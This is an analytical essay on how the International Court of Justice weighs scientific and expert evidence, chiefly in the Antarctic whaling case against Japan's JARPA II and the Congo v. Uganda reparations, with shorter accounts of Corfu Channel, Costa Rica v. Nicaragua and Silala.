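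Article VIII of the convention lets any government give its nationals a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on numbers and other conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the convention. Permit holders must process the whales as far as practicable, so they may sell the meat. The states nominate most members of the commission's Scientific Committee, which comments on proposed permits but cannot block them.

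Japan started a research programme called JARPA in 1987, in the first season after the ban took effect for it. Over 18 years its whalers killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales. In November 2005 Japan began JARPA II, which had no end date. Japan raised the yearly target for minke whales from 400 to 850 and added targets of 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Its four aims for the programme were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition between whale species, trace how whale stocks shift, and improve how the commission manages minke whales.

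Australia took Japan to the Court in May 2010, and New Zealand later intervened. Australia called JARPA II a guise for commercial whaling. Article VIII exempts whaling "for purposes of scientific research" from the catch limits, so the case depended almost entirely on whether the programme met that description. If it did not, Japan had been breaking the ban every year since 2005.

### How the scientists gave evidence

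After rebuking experts for appearing as counsel in *Pulp Mills*, the Court organised the expert evidence in this case well in advance. In October 2012, eight months before the hearings, it asked each side which experts it would call. Each side filed its experts' full statements in April 2013 and replied in writing to the other's by the end of May.

Australia called Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Nick Gales, the chief scientist of Australia's Antarctic programme. Japan called Lars Walløe, a retired Oslo professor who advised the Norwegian government on marine mammals. Each answered questions from lawyers for both sides and from several judges. Mangel (2016) recalled in *Whales, science, and scientific whaling in the International Court of Justice* that he had a consulting agreement with the Australian Attorney General's office, and that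 the office kept its legal strategy from him to protect his independence.

The Court pointed out that nobody who had designed JARPA II gave evidence. Japan had two other scientists in its delegation, but neither addressed the judges, so Walløe was the only scientist to speak for the programme. In its defence, he said that JARPA II had already produced valuable information and that he thought the minke target was about the right size, based on calculations that the Court never received. He also openly acknowledged the programme's faults, and the judges used many of these concessions.

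| What Walløe said | What the Court concluded |
|---|---|
| Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they set sample sizes | Experts from both sides agreed that the minke target lacked transparency |
| Funding seemed to have influenced the sample sizes, which he did not mind | Money as well as science had shaped the programme |
| The fin whale plan was "not very well conceived", because most fin whales lived north of the research area and the ships could take only smaller ones | Japan could not sample fin whales at random, although it had named random sampling as a feature of research whaling |
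| The six-year period used to calculate sample sizes was "arbitrary" | Japan had no consistent explanation for the period |
| The programme could co-operate better with other Japanese institutes | The Court would have expected more co-operation |

The judgment does not record who asked each question, so some of these concessions may have been answers to a judge or to Japan's own lawyer. An expert cannot make admissions on a government's behalf, but a scientist is more believable when he criticises the side that called him than when he supports it.

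Japan itself gave another damaging answer when one of the judges asked what study it had made of non-lethal methods before setting its targets. Japan cited two documents. The first was a one-page summary of a disagreement within the Scientific Committee in 1997. The second was an unpublished paper from 2007, two years after JARPA II began. It discussed the earlier programme and described lethal methods as "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research. The judge didn't need scientific training to ask for the study or to see that Japan did not have one.

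### The standard of review

Before the judges could weigh this evidence, they had to decide how closely to examine a decision that the convention leaves to each government. Japan first argued that the judges could ask only whether its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Australia wanted them to look at the programme's design, implementation and results. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted that its decision had to be "objectively reasonable", a test from trade law.

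The International Court of Justice set out its approach in paragraphs 61 to 69 of its judgment. Article VIII lets a government refuse a permit or attach conditions to it, but whether the whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". Otherwise, a government could exempt itself from the convention by calling any hunt research.

The Court therefore asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research, and whether its design and implementation, in the use of lethal methods, were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". A programme had to pass both tests, so one that involved real research could still fail if it killed more whales than its aims justified.

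The Court then looked to Japan, as the state that had granted the permits, to explain the objective basis for that decision. It said it would not settle disagreements about scientific policy or about whether people should hunt whales.

In later paragraphs, the judges said they would not ask whether Japan's aims were scientifically important, whether its methods were the best available, or what motivated individual officials. A government could also want to keep its whaling fleet in business, as long as the research aims alone justified the programme. It could sell the meat to pay for the research, but it could not kill extra whales to raise money.

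This standard suits judges trained in law. They would need to know a lot about whales to decide whether a plan is good science, but much less to notice that its figures contradict each other or that its designers never gave a reason for an important choice. The drawback is that the state under review chooses the aims.

### Refusing to define science

The convention does not define "scientific research", so Australia had asked Mangel to develop criteria. As Mangel later summarised them, a research programme in this field needs a conceptual framework that leads to testable predictions, and it must set its sample sizes by sound statistical reasoning. It must also avoid harming the stocks it studies, and other scientists must regularly review its proposals and results. He concluded that JARPA II collected data but was not a programme for purposes of scientific research.

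Australia's lawyers put a slightly different version to the Court, in which researchers could kill whales only if no other method would work. The Court considered each criterion in paragraphs 73 to 86:

- On predictions, the experts agreed that research should start from particular questions, but disagreed about how specific a hypothesis had to be.
- On killing whales, Article VIII expressly allows it. The whaling commission's agreed recommendations ask governments to consider other methods, but do not make killing a last resort.
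- On peer review, the judges accepted that it is common practice but not that research without it stops being research. The convention has its own system of review by the Scientific Committee.
- On harm to stocks, everyone accepted the criterion, and Australia did not claim that JARPA II would cause such harm.

The Court rejected the list as a legal test because it thought the criteria mostly described one expert's view of well-conceived research, whereas the judges had to interpret a treaty. It then declined to offer its own definition.

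The Court then answered its first question in a single paragraph, finding that JARPA II could "broadly be characterized as 'scientific research'". The programme's aims fell within categories that the Scientific Committee recognised, and scientific staff collected and analysed data systematically. The only remaining question was whether the programme was reasonable.

### How Japan arrived at 850 minke whales

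Japan's researchers listed what they wanted to measure, such as the share of mature females that were pregnant, and decided which measurements required dead whales. They calculated how many whales each measurement would need under different assumptions, chose a figure for each, and then set one total for each species. Australia accepted the formula used in the calculations but challenged the researchers' choices.

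The pregnancy figures in Japan's plan show how much those choices matter. The table gives the number of minke whales researchers would have to kill each year to detect a decline in the pregnancy rate, assuming 90 per cent of mature females were pregnant at the start.

| Yearly decline to detect | Whales a year in a six-year study | Whales a year in a 12-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
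| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

Japan's researchers wanted to detect a decline of between 1 and 1.5 per cent within six years, which required 663 to 1,617 whales a year. To detect a 1.5 per cent decline, they would kill 3,978 whales in a six-year study but only 1,044 in a 12-year one, because a steady decline adds up to a larger change over 12 years and is easier to distinguish from chance. A six-year study would give an earlier warning, and Japan said it wanted to detect changes promptly.

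The Court said that it was "not in a position" to decide whether one value in the table had scientific advantages over another. But the judges were concerned that Japan had hardly explained its choices. Japan had used six measurements to set the minke target and gave detailed reasons for only one of them, the age at which whales mature. Yet the choices consistently led to a figure of around 850. The judges thought this supported Australia's theory that Japan had started with the total and worked backwards.

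Japan's explanation for the six-year period also changed. In its written pleadings, Japan said it needed at least three sets of data from each area, which its ships visited only every other season. At the hearings, it first said the period matched the Scientific Committee's reviews of JARPA II, then withdrew this and cited the review period for the commission's method of setting catch limits. The Court held that six years might well be reasonable but found the lack of a consistent explanation "problematic".

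The plan for the larger whales had a more basic fault. Japan had used a 12-year period for fin whales and humpbacks but would review the whole programme every six years, so at the first review it would lack the data on two of the three species whose competition it wanted to model. The data would still have been inadequate after 12 years, because Japan's own researchers had calculated that they needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect a particular change in the age of maturity, and the plan provided for 50.

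This is the Court's strongest reasoning because it relies on Japan's own figures. It also weakened the case for killing 850 minke whales. Japan had justified the increase from 400 mainly by the new research on the ecosystem and competition between species. If the samples of the other two species were too small for that research, the research could hardly justify a much larger sample of minke whales. Mangel also testified that a smaller catch would give almost the same accuracy, and Japan did not refute him.

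The judges were more cautious where the experts contradicted each other. Australia's experts doubted that the plugs in whales' ears were a reliable guide to age, and saw little value in examining the whales' stomachs because scientists already knew what they ate. Walløe disagreed. The Court called this a matter of scientific opinion and left it unresolved. Since both sides accepted that nobody can examine a whale's organs or stomach without killing it, the judges held that lethal methods were not unreasonable in themselves.

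### What the programme did in practice

Japan's whalers met their targets only in the first season, when the plan called for just ten fin whales and no humpbacks.

| Species | Yearly target | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in 2005–06, 505 in 2006–07, 551 in 2007–08, 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13; about 450 a year on average |
| Fin | 50, after a two-year trial with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons, ten of them in the first |
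| Humpback | 50, after the same trial with a target of zero | None |

Japan had caught no humpbacks, at the request of the whaling commission's chair. It attributed its low catch of fin whales to sabotage by anti-whaling activists and to its main ship's inability to haul larger whales aboard. It attributed its low catch of minke whales to the sabotage and a fire on the ship in 2006–07. The judges accepted that sabotage might have reduced some catches, but noted that the minke catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 before the incidents Japan described.

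Japan insisted that the smaller catches could still produce useful results if the research took longer or accepted less accuracy. This answer hurt its case, because the judges then asked why it had needed 850 whales. When Japan said that it could study fin whales and humpbacks without killing them, the judges similarly reasoned that killing them was not strictly necessary for the model.

The argument about the minke whales is a little unfair, because a research team that gets half its samples will try to use them whether or not the original target was too high. It is more revealing that Japan never revised its aims or targets to fit the data it could get, and that its permits still authorised 50 humpbacks a year long after it had stopped trying to catch any.

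The judges had already found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and use more non-lethal methods, such as small skin samples or satellite tags. The convention did not forbid killing where an alternative existed, but Japan accepted that it had to give due regard to the commission's recommendations. Japan also told the Court that it killed no more whales than necessary, which it could hardly have known without looking into the alternatives.

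The Court also criticised the lack of an end date and said a "time frame with intermediary targets" would have been more appropriate. It took that phrase from guidelines the whaling commission endorsed in 2008, three years after Japan wrote its plan, so this criticism deserves less weight than the others.

By the time of the case, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither related to the programme's aims. Japan had also submitted eight papers to the Scientific Committee, but six were voyage reports. The judges called this output limited, while accepting that the main results would come only after the six-year and 12-year periods.

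### The ruling

On 31 March 2014 the Court held by twelve votes to four that JARPA II's permits fell outside Article VIII and that Japan had broken the ban on commercial whaling in every year since 2005. It found by the same majority that Japan's catches of fin whales had also broken two narrower rules, one covering factory ships and the other covering a whale sanctuary in the Southern Ocean. The Court found by thirteen votes to three that Japan had met its duty to submit its plans to the Scientific Committee in advance.

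Because JARPA II was still running, the Court went beyond a declaration and ordered Japan to revoke its existing permits for the programme and grant no more for it. Australia had also asked the Court to prohibit any future whaling that was not for research. The judges saw no need, since the convention already forbade it, and said they expected Japan to take account of their reasoning before issuing any future permits.

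The judges never said how many whales it would have been reasonable to kill. They were ruling on one set of permits and did not have to, but Japan had little guidance on what an acceptable programme would look like.

### Whether the judges should have deferred to Japan

The International Court of Justice's summaries of the judges' individual opinions show how deeply they disagreed about their own role. Owada, the Japanese judge, argued in dissent that the convention leaves the design of research mainly to the government that grants the permit. He said the Court should presume good faith and require Australia to prove bad faith with conclusive evidence. He also argued that judges were not professionally qualified to say what counts as research, and that they could not call a programme's design unreasonable without making a scientific assessment.

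Owada also accused the majority of misusing the test it had borrowed from trade disputes. He said the test stops a tribunal in those disputes from replacing a government's scientific assessment with its own, but the Court had used the same words to carry out a fresh assessment.

Xue voted with the majority but shared some of this concern. She thought that judges who ask whether a programme's design fits its aims will inevitably assess its scientific merit. In her view, whether JARPA II involved research was a question of fact, and Australia had the burden of proof. She still found against Japan because it had not explained its sample sizes satisfactorily, and she added that technical complexity did not excuse this failure.

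Keith offered the best reply to the dissenters. He asked whether Japan's decision was "justifiable", meaning supported by coherent scientific reasoning, which did not require the judges to agree with it. He found that the Japanese authorities had given little or no real consideration to the alternatives on the main issues. The court therefore had little or no reasoning on those issues to defer to.

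Keith's answer works well for the sample sizes and the missing study of non-lethal methods, but less well for the published output. A judge cannot tell whether two papers in six years is a poor result for Antarctic fieldwork without knowing what similar programmes produce, and the judgment does not compare JARPA II with any.

Abraham objected mainly to how the majority handled the burden of proof. The majority had repeatedly asked Japan for explanations, found that the answers raised doubts, and treated those doubts as enough to rule against Japan. He would have found against it only for a manifest mismatch between the programme's aims and its methods. Bennouna also questioned whether a series of concerns could amount to a breach, and he thought the comparison between targets and catches was irrelevant.

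The burden of proof did shift to Japan. The Court concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that JARPA II was reasonable, so any remaining uncertainty counted against Japan. But Japan was relying on an exemption, and only its officials and scientists knew why they had chosen a target of 850 minke whales. If Australia had had to prove that no good reason existed, Japan could have improved its chances by saying less.

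Abraham and Yusuf also thought the ruling implicitly accused Japan of bad faith. This does not follow from the test, since an honest government can overestimate how many whales it needs. Xue and Bennouna raised a stronger, related objection that flawed research does not become commercial whaling, which two of the three rules mentioned. The majority answered that the convention would have a gap if some whaling counted as neither research nor commerce. It therefore applied the bans to all whaling outside Article VIII except aboriginal subsistence hunting. Bhandari wanted the Court to go further and declare JARPA II commercial.

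Yusuf thought the judges should have used the convention's own rules and guidelines instead of a test that is not in it. He pointed out that the Scientific Committee had reviewed JARPA II in 2005 without recommending against it, as it had done with other proposals, and that it later found some of the data useful.

However, the committee's silence is weak evidence of approval, because it generally does not adopt the majority's view when its members disagree. In 2005, 63 participants refused to join the review because the committee had not finished assessing the earlier programme, and they submitted separate criticism of the new plan's aims and methods. Even if the programme produced useful data, that would not show that Japan had to kill 850 whales a year to get it.

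### Whether the Court defined science after all

Sebutinde agreed with the result but wanted the Court to spell out its criteria. She would have taken them from the convention's Schedule and the commission's guidelines. A programme would need defined aims and an appropriate method, and it could kill only as many whales as those aims required. It could not endanger the stock, and the government would have to let the Scientific Committee comment first. Governments would then have known the requirements before they designed a programme.

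Gogarty and Lawrence (2017), in *The ICJ Whaling Case*, argue that the Court defined science while denying that it was doing so. The judges relied on JARPA II's stated aims, systematic data collection and scientific staff to find that it was broadly research, but they did not explain why these features mattered more than peer review, rigour or novelty. Gogarty and Lawrence also call the test circular, because each state sets the aims that the Court will judge it by.

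They are right that the Court applied a definition, since nobody can classify a programme without some idea of what the category includes. But the definition was so broad that it hardly affected the outcome of this case. The circularity matters more, because a government could set very ambitious aims to justify a large catch, or vague ones that almost any catch would serve. The duty to explain limits both tactics, though. A government with vague aims will struggle to show why it needs 850 whales and not 400, and Japan lost even though its aims were ambitious.

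Gogarty and Lawrence think the Court should have used its power to call its own experts and then interpreted "scientific research" with their help. Mangel is more satisfied, writing that the judges' questions and opinions showed a grasp of testable questions, sample sizes and the links between models and data, even if they could not have done the statistics themselves. He would reserve court-appointed experts for cases where complex technical evidence conflicts. Mangel was the winning side's witness, so he had reason to like the outcome. But the Court had also rejected his criteria, and its detailed treatment of the sample sizes supports his assessment.

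A court-appointed expert would probably not have changed the ruling against JARPA II, because the programme's worst faults were visible in its own documents. But an expert could have told the judges whether ear plugs are a reliable guide to a whale's age and roughly how many minke whales a sound programme would need. The judges could then have given clearer guidance about the next programme.

### How Japan responded

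Japan said it was deeply disappointed but would comply. It cancelled JARPA II and caught no whales in the Southern Ocean in the 2014–15 season, although it kept hunting in the North Pacific under a programme that was not part of the case. In 2015–16 it returned to the Antarctic with a new research programme, NEWREP-A. According to Gogarty and Lawrence, Japan planned to kill 333 minke whales in the first season and about 4,000 over 12 years.

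The new plan met several of the Court's criticisms. It covered a fixed period, left out fin whales and humpbacks, and set a target of 333 minke whales, about 60 per cent lower than before. That target was still more than three times Japan's minke catch in 2012–13. Two members of the Scientific Committee wrote in *Nature* that Japan had "failed to alter its plans in any meaningful way". Japan replied that it had given due regard to the committee's recommendations.

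Australia could not ask the Court to decide who was right. It had brought the first case under general declarations in which both countries accepted the Court's jurisdiction, but in 2015 Japan changed its declaration to exclude disputes about research on, or the conservation, management or exploitation of, "living resources of the sea". The change was lawful. The 2014 judgment still bound Japan, but its orders covered only JARPA II.

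Japan then left the whaling convention and its commission on 30 June 2019. It ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The defeat in court was probably only one reason, since in 2018 the commission had also rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again.

Japan could avoid further cases while it was still a member because the convention has no jurisdiction clause and a state can change its general declaration on its own. If the convention had contained one, Japan would have had to either accept the Court's review of NEWREP-A or leave the convention, and it might have left sooner than it did.

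## Congo v. Uganda and other cases with questioned or court-appointed experts

The Court decided both *Pulp Mills* and *Whaling in the Antarctic* without appointing an expert. Article 50 of its Statute lets it commission its own experts, however, and by 2022 it had used that power five times in four disputes.

| Year of appointment | Case | Experts | Task | Who wanted them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
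| 1948 | *Corfu Channel* (United Kingdom v. Albania) | Three naval officers | Say whether people on the Albanian coast could have seen ships laying mines | The Court |
| 1949 | *Corfu Channel*, compensation | Two Dutch naval experts | Check Britain's figures for two damaged ships | The Court |
| 1984 | *Gulf of Maine* (Canada/United States) | One technical expert | Help describe the maritime boundary and prepare the charts | Both states |
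| 2016 | *Maritime Delimitation* (Costa Rica v. Nicaragua) | Two geographers | Survey the coast at a river mouth | The Court and Costa Rica; Nicaragua thought it unnecessary |
| 2020 | *Armed Activities* (Congo v. Uganda) | An epidemiologist, a conflict researcher, a minerals analyst and an accountant | Estimate deaths, looted resources and damaged property | The Court and Congo; Uganda objected |

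### Corfu Channel: what a lookout could see

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, so it argued that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge. This argument depended on what a lookout on the coast could see.

The Court chose three naval officers, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. They first answered its questions from the documents. The judges then sent them to the coast, where they visited the lookout posts and tested visibility at night. The officers concluded that coastguards keeping a normal watch must have noticed the minelaying. The Court gave this opinion great weight and in April 1949 held Albania responsible.

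Albania took no part in the compensation stage, so the judges had only Britain's figures and asked two experts from the Dutch navy to check them. The experts valued the destroyer *Saumarez*, a total loss, at £716,780, compared with the £700,087 Britain had claimed. They put the damage to the other ship, *Volage*, at £90,800, compared with £93,812 claimed. The Court awarded the claimed amount for both ships, because it could not award more than Britain had asked for *Saumarez* and thought the difference for *Volage* too small to matter.

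In *Gulf of Maine*, Canada and the United States jointly asked for a technical expert to help put the boundary into coordinates and charts. The judges appointed one and annexed the expert's report to their judgment.

Al-Khasawneh and Simma cited both cases in 2010 to show that Article 50 worked in practice. They also said that the chemistry of a polluted river was very different from visibility off the Albanian coast, and concluded that the Court needed experts all the more. That is reasonable, but three sailors can agree about visibility by looking from a headland, so these early successes are little evidence of how well experts would resolve harder questions.

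### Costa Rica and Nicaragua question each other's scientists

Costa Rica and Nicaragua share a border along the San Juan River. In 2010 Costa Rica sued Nicaragua over dredging and over channels dug in disputed land near the river's mouth. A year later, Nicaragua sued over a road that Costa Rica had built along the bank. The Court joined the two cases and heard them in April 2015.

In December 2014 the judges told Costa Rica and Nicaragua that they would find it useful to hear the experts whose reports were in the written pleadings. They named Colin Thorne, for Costa Rica, and Mathias Kondolf, for Nicaragua. Devaney notes that a state cannot call the other side's expert, so without this request either government could have filed a report without having its author testify.

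Seven scientists gave evidence, five of them for Nicaragua. The Court replaced the opening questions from each expert's own side with a written summary, so the oral evidence began with cross-examination. Some of the procedure was still unsettled. When Costa Rica chose not to question one of Nicaragua's experts, Nicaragua treated this as an admission that his evidence was beyond challenge. Costa Rica replied that questioning him would not have helped its case, and a judge then questioned him.

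The evidence on the road mattered most on the question of sediment. The experts disagreed about how much the road was adding to the river, but the Court concluded from their estimates that it contributed at most 2 per cent of the river's total load. In December 2015 the Court held that Nicaragua had not proved significant harm, but that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact before building the road. The Court had reasoned in much the same way about phosphorus in *Pulp Mills*, but this time both sides had been able to question the experts who made the estimates.

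Governments still choose and pay their experts, and Nicaragua relied heavily on a report it had commissioned from Kondolf for the case. Devaney would separate "consulting" experts, who help a state build its argument, from "independent" ones, who testify. No one who had worked on the written pleadings could testify. This would make testimony more credible, but each government would have to pay for two sets of specialists, and a small field may not have enough of them. A government could also still choose an independent expert whose views it already knew.

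### Valuing the damaged wetland

The 2015 judgment also held that Nicaragua had dug its channels on Costa Rican territory and owed compensation. The two governments could not agree on the amount, so the Court had to set compensation for environmental damage for the first time. It ruled on 2 February 2018 after written pleadings only, without appointing or questioning any experts.

Costa Rica valued what the wetland would no longer provide over 50 years, including timber, clean air and protection from floods, at about $2.9 million. Nicaragua calculated that conserving a similar area until the damaged one recovered would cost at most about $35,000. The judges adopted neither method, but said they would take elements from either where these offered a reasonable basis. They made an "overall assessment" and awarded $120,000 for the lost goods and services. Costa Rica's expenses, the cost of restoration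 and interest brought the total to $378,890.59. Costa Rica had claimed about $6.7 million.

According to Devaney, Judge Gevorgian thought the Court's reasoning was insufficient, and Judge Donoghue thought the Court had designed its method to avoid more fact-finding. Devaney accepts that a state claiming damages has a particular duty to prove its own loss, which makes appointing an expert less necessary. But an environmental economist could have told the judges which parts of each method were sound. Since the judges did not say which parts they had used, a government facing a similar claim would learn little from the award about how to calculate damages.

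### Two geographers on a moving coast

On the same day, the Court drew the two countries' maritime boundary, this time with help from experts it had appointed. Governments' views on such experts seem to depend on the case they are arguing. In 2014 Nicaragua suggested a neutral expert in the earlier case, and Costa Rica saw no need for one. When the Court proposed experts for the boundary in April 2016, Costa Rica welcomed the idea and asked for a committee of three geographers, while Nicaragua thought a site visit unnecessary.

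The Court appointed Eric Fouache of France and Francisco Gutiérrez of Spain. Devaney found no information about how it had identified them, but neither government objected to either man. The judges asked them four questions:

- Where exactly does the right bank of the river meet the sea at low water?
- Which point on land is now closest to the place where an 1897 award began the land boundary?
- Is there a sandbank or other feature between those points, and does it stay above water at high tide?
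- How likely is the area to change in the short and long term?

These questions left the law to the judges. The experts could say where the sand was without having to decide which country owned it.

Fouache and Gutiérrez visited in December 2016 and March 2017 to see the coast in both the wet and dry seasons. Their 92-page report documents each step, including the failures. When they searched for an old boundary marker by pushing iron rods into the sand, for example, they could not get the rods deeper than 50 centimetres. Costa Rica sent comments on the report, but neither government asked to question the experts. Judge Tomka asked the only question from the bench, in writing.

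The judges relied heavily on the survey, as Gevorgian remarked. Because the coast was unstable, they began the permanent maritime boundary at a fixed point two nautical miles offshore and joined it to the shore by a line that moves with the coast. This is one of the better uses of an expert in the Court's history, because the geographers' forecast of further change led the judges to write a ruling that would still work after the coast had moved.

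The success was partly due to the two governments, which supplied maps, satellite images and local surveyors and let the experts in. The Court cannot order a state to admit its experts, so Devaney proposes adding a duty to give them reasonable access. A Practice Direction could state that duty, but the Court still could not force a state to let the experts in.

### Silala: when the experts agree

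In 2016 Chile sued Bolivia over the Silala, a small watercourse that rises in Bolivian wetlands and flows into Chile. Bolivia had argued that the water crossed the border only because a railway company had dug channels in 1928. If that was true, Chile might have had no right to a share of the water.

Each government hired its own hydrologists. Chile's included Howard Wheater, who had spoken for Argentina as expert counsel in *Pulp Mills* but now appeared as an expert whom Bolivia's lawyers could question. Bolivia's consultants found that water would flow into Chile even without the channels. The two teams still disagreed about how much the channels added, but Bolivia came to accept that the Silala was an international watercourse under the ordinary rules. Chile accepted that Bolivia could remove the channels from Bolivian territory, so the size of their effect no longer mattered much.

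In its judgment of 1 December 2022, the Court found that six of the eight claims and counter-claims no longer had any object because the parties now agreed on them. It rejected the other two and never had to choose between the hydrologists' models.

Experts hired by governments can therefore settle a scientific question without the judges' help, if the measurements are clear enough and the governments are willing to listen. The Court can encourage this by asking for reports early and making the experts available for questions, but it cannot rely on this happening, since a government with more at stake might have kept its old position or looked for other consultants.

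### Congo v. Uganda: the appointment

Article 50 had its hardest test so far in a case about war damage. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that Uganda had unlawfully sent troops into the Democratic Republic of the Congo between August 1998 and June 2003 and had occupied the district of Ituri. It left the two governments to agree on compensation. When they failed, the Court set the amount in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022).

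Congo claimed compensation for the deaths of 180,000 civilians, but its evidence was weak. Its victim forms recorded only 5,440 deaths. Most of the forms did not name the person who had died, and many blamed Rwanda or armed groups whose actions Uganda was not responsible for.

In July 2020 the Court told both sides that it wanted an expert opinion on loss of life, natural resources and property. Congo agreed. Uganda objected strongly, saying this would relieve Congo of its duty to prove its claim and hand that task to others. It added that there was "no evidence for the experts to assess". Yusuf had raised the same concern about the burden of proof two years earlier.

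The Court went ahead and proposed four names. Uganda objected to three of them, and in October 2020 the Court appointed all four:

- Debarati Guha-Sapir, a Belgian professor of public health, and Henrik Urdal, the director of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, estimated the number of deaths.
- Michael Nest, an Australian specialist in conflict minerals, estimated the value of the looted resources.
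- Geoffrey Senogles, a British accountant, dealt with damaged property and the compensation due for each death.

The four experts worked from the case file and public documents, and the Court had their report by 21 December, ten weeks after it appointed them. Both governments commented on the report in writing, the experts replied, and lawyers for each side questioned them at hearings in April 2021. These steps answered the old complaint that nobody tests the Court's own experts.

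### Counting the dead

The two experts on deaths gave national totals that were about 340 times apart, because they had counted different things.

Guha-Sapir used 38 surveys to estimate "excess deaths", meaning deaths above the number expected without the war. These include people who died of hunger or disease as well as those killed by soldiers. She put the total at nearly 5 million. To reach a figure for Uganda, she used Congo's method, which divided the total by ten for caution and multiplied the result by 0.45 for Uganda's share of responsibility, giving about 224,000.

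Urdal used an Uppsala University database of individual violent incidents, drawn mainly from press reports and non-governmental organisations. He counted 14,663 civilians killed directly in the conflict nationwide, including 5,769 in Ituri. He told the Court that this was "almost certainly an underestimate" and that nobody could calculate the margin of error.

The judges set aside Guha-Sapir's estimate. She had acknowledged at the hearing that the excess deaths had no single cause, and the surveys could not show how many resulted from Uganda's unlawful acts. The Court also said there was no basis in law or fact for the 45 per cent share, which was derived from the proportion of Congolese territory under Ugandan influence.

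Urdal's count was more useful to the judges, but only when combined with a legal rule about occupying powers. His database attributed just 32 civilian deaths to clashes involving Ugandan troops. But Uganda was the occupying power in Ituri, so it also had a duty to protect people there from violence by others. The International Court of Justice therefore required Uganda to show that particular deaths in Ituri were not due to its failure to meet that duty. Uganda did not, so it was liable for at least the 5,769 deaths there. Outside Ituri, Congo still had to prove Uganda's responsibility.

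The Court also considered United Nations reports. It gave the most weight to the Mapping Report, a 2010 survey of wartime atrocities, because at least two independent sources supported each entry. It concluded that Uganda owed reparation for between 10,000 and 15,000 deaths. That range is a small fraction of Guha-Sapir's figure but close to Urdal's national total, so the judges did not reject all their experts on the death toll.

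The judges did not explain how they reached the range, and just before giving it they said the evidence was insufficient for "even an approximate number". Readers can guess by comparing the range with Urdal's numbers, but those were incomplete, and the judges gave neither a correction for the missing deaths nor a share for Uganda outside Ituri. If his numbers had been complete, 10,000 deaths would mean that Uganda was responsible for everyone killed in Ituri and about 48 per cent of the 8,894 people killed elsewhere, and 15,000 would be slightly more than his total for the whole country.

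### The accountant and the minerals analyst

Senogles proposed $30,000 for each death, based on the practice of the UN commission that compensated victims of Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. The Court found that he had not justified using those rates for Congo. The commission had required evidence of actual losses for the type of claim he chose. Its simpler procedure, which had a lower standard of proof, paid from $2,500 for an individual to $10,000 for a family.

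His work on property was less useful to the Court. It had asked him to use the case file and public documents, particularly UN reports, but he relied only on Congo's claims. For private homes in Ituri, he took the numbers from one of Congo's tables, which listed 13,609 dwellings, although Congo had claimed for 8,693. He reduced other items by 25, 40 or 50 per cent to allow for weak evidence, without explaining the percentages. The judges found that he had added nothing relevant and used the UN reports instead.

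Nest's report was the one the judges trusted. For each resource, he estimated the quantity produced in the areas where Ugandan troops were present and multiplied it by the international price, reduced by 35 per cent to reflect local conditions and then adjusted for inflation. He multiplied the result by a "proxy tax", his estimate of the share that soldiers and officials had taken through theft, fees and taxes.

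Nest's estimate for gold fit the legal question well. Uganda was liable for looting by anyone in Ituri but only for looting by its own troops elsewhere, so Nest counted what all armed groups had taken in Ituri and only the Ugandans' share outside it. As a result, Ituri accounted for $35.4 million of his final figure of $45.9 million, although he estimated that it produced only about 45 per cent of the area's gold.

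Nest's total for all resources was $58.9 million. The Court called his method "convincing overall" and awarded $60 million. The two figures are not fully comparable because the judges left out tin and tungsten, allowed less for timber than he had, and added something for wildlife killed in the national parks, which they had not asked him to value.

The Court did not ask its own experts to assess Congo's largest claim, for damage to its whole economy. Congo relied on a study by two University of Kinshasa experts, who used a model developed by the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler. Uganda then hired Collier and Hoeffler, who criticised the study's data and its assumption that the Congolese economy would have grown without the war. The judges said that a model fit for academic or policy work was not necessarily reliable enough for an award of damages, and rejected the claim.

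| Type of damage | Congo's final claim | What the Court's experts estimated | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $4,350 million | 14,663 deaths nationally (Urdal) or about 224,000 attributable to Uganda (Guha-Sapir); $30,000 per death (Senogles) | $225 million |
| Property | $240 million | Congo's own figures, some with discounts (Senogles) | $40 million |
| Natural resources | $1,044 million | $58.9 million (Nest) | $60 million |
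| The wider economy | $5,714 million | Outside their task | Nothing |
| Total | $11,348 million | | $325 million |

Congo received just under 3 per cent of what it had claimed, payable in five yearly instalments from September 2022.

### Whether the Court explained its figures

The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* observed that the ruling raised new questions about evidence and the judicial function. The most troubling is how the judges arrived at their numbers. They usually explained why they rejected an expert's figure, but they hardly explained their own figures, except those for natural resources.

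The $225 million for harm to people is the clearest example. It is a "global sum", a single undivided amount for deaths, injuries, sexual violence, the recruitment of child soldiers and the displacement of perhaps 100,000 to 500,000 people in Ituri alone. At Senogles's rate, 10,000 deaths alone would have cost $300 million, so the judges must have had a much lower value in mind, but they never named one. They also said that Uganda could afford the total and that they therefore did not need to consider reducing it. Without a published calculation, nobody can check whether Uganda's finances had already influenced the amount.

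All fourteen judges voted for the natural resources award, for which the Court had an expert's method to rely on. Two voted against the sums for people and property, for which it had no such method. They may have had other reasons, but judges probably find it easier to agree on a sum when they can see how it was calculated.

The Court's approach has much in its favor, however. Its duty was to judge the experts' work, and some of that work was poor. If it had accepted Senogles's discounts because he was independent, it would have let him make the decision. It also could not average two death counts that measured different things. Its main alternative was to require Congo to prove each injury, as Uganda urged. Most victims would then have received nothing, because the war had destroyed much of the evidence. The commission that settled claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia had faced the same problem.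 It accepted weaker proof of the amount of damage and awarded less money in return, and the Court followed its example.

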